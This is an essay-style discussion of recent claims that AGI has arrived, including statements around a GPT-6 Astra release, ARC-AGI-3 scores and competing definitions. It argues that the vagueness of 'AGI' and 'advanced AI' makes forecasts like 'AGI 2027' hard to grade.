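OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival, and welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler (2026), who quotes the briefing in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, thinks the term has become marketing. It used to matter more because an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made reaching AGI a contractual trigger. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, then said flatly that "AGI has arrived".

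*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. There is also no generally accepted test. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 99.9% when the setup let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. But the organization behind the puzzles warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system is AGI.

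Others had declared AGI before Astra. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*) that current language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do. They wrote that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" but that clear cases don't need one. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet.

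Much of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against six approaches to defining AGI. Only the approach based on task performance supported the claim. Three others, including one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not. An economic approach required evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the last did not give a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so some of the results may be out of date, but the six approaches would still measure different things if the evidence were updated.

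The phrase "advanced AI" is also vague, even when it means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The people could be average adults or leading experts, and "most" could refer to the number of tasks or to the hours people spend on them. Many philosophers apply Thomason's rule for the undecided future to vague words, using a word's reasonable precise meanings in place of histories. If advanced AI has already arrived on some of the phrase's reasonable precise meanings but not on others, then under this rule "The first arrival of advanced AI still lies in the future" is neither true nor false in 2026.

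The word "may" mostly avoids the dispute about the open future, but the claim's truth still depends on how "advanced AI" is defined. If advanced AI has already arrived, it can no longer arrive for the first time. So "advanced AI may arrive some day" is false on the loose definitions, under which it already has, and true on the strict ones if arrival is still open. This disagreement doesn't depend on how the future unfolds, and learning more about the models may not settle it either.

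If AI keeps improving until it meets even the strictest reasonable definition in 2035, everyone can agree that it had arrived by 2040, though they may disagree about the year. Vagueness about the event therefore prevents people from grading a prediction only if the deadline falls while they can still reasonably disagree about whether the event has happened. "AGI 2027" has such a deadline. Brockman may be right that people will one day look back and agree on a date, but they could do so by settling on a definition that nobody had adopted in 2026, which would make the date a poor basis for grading anyone's forecast.
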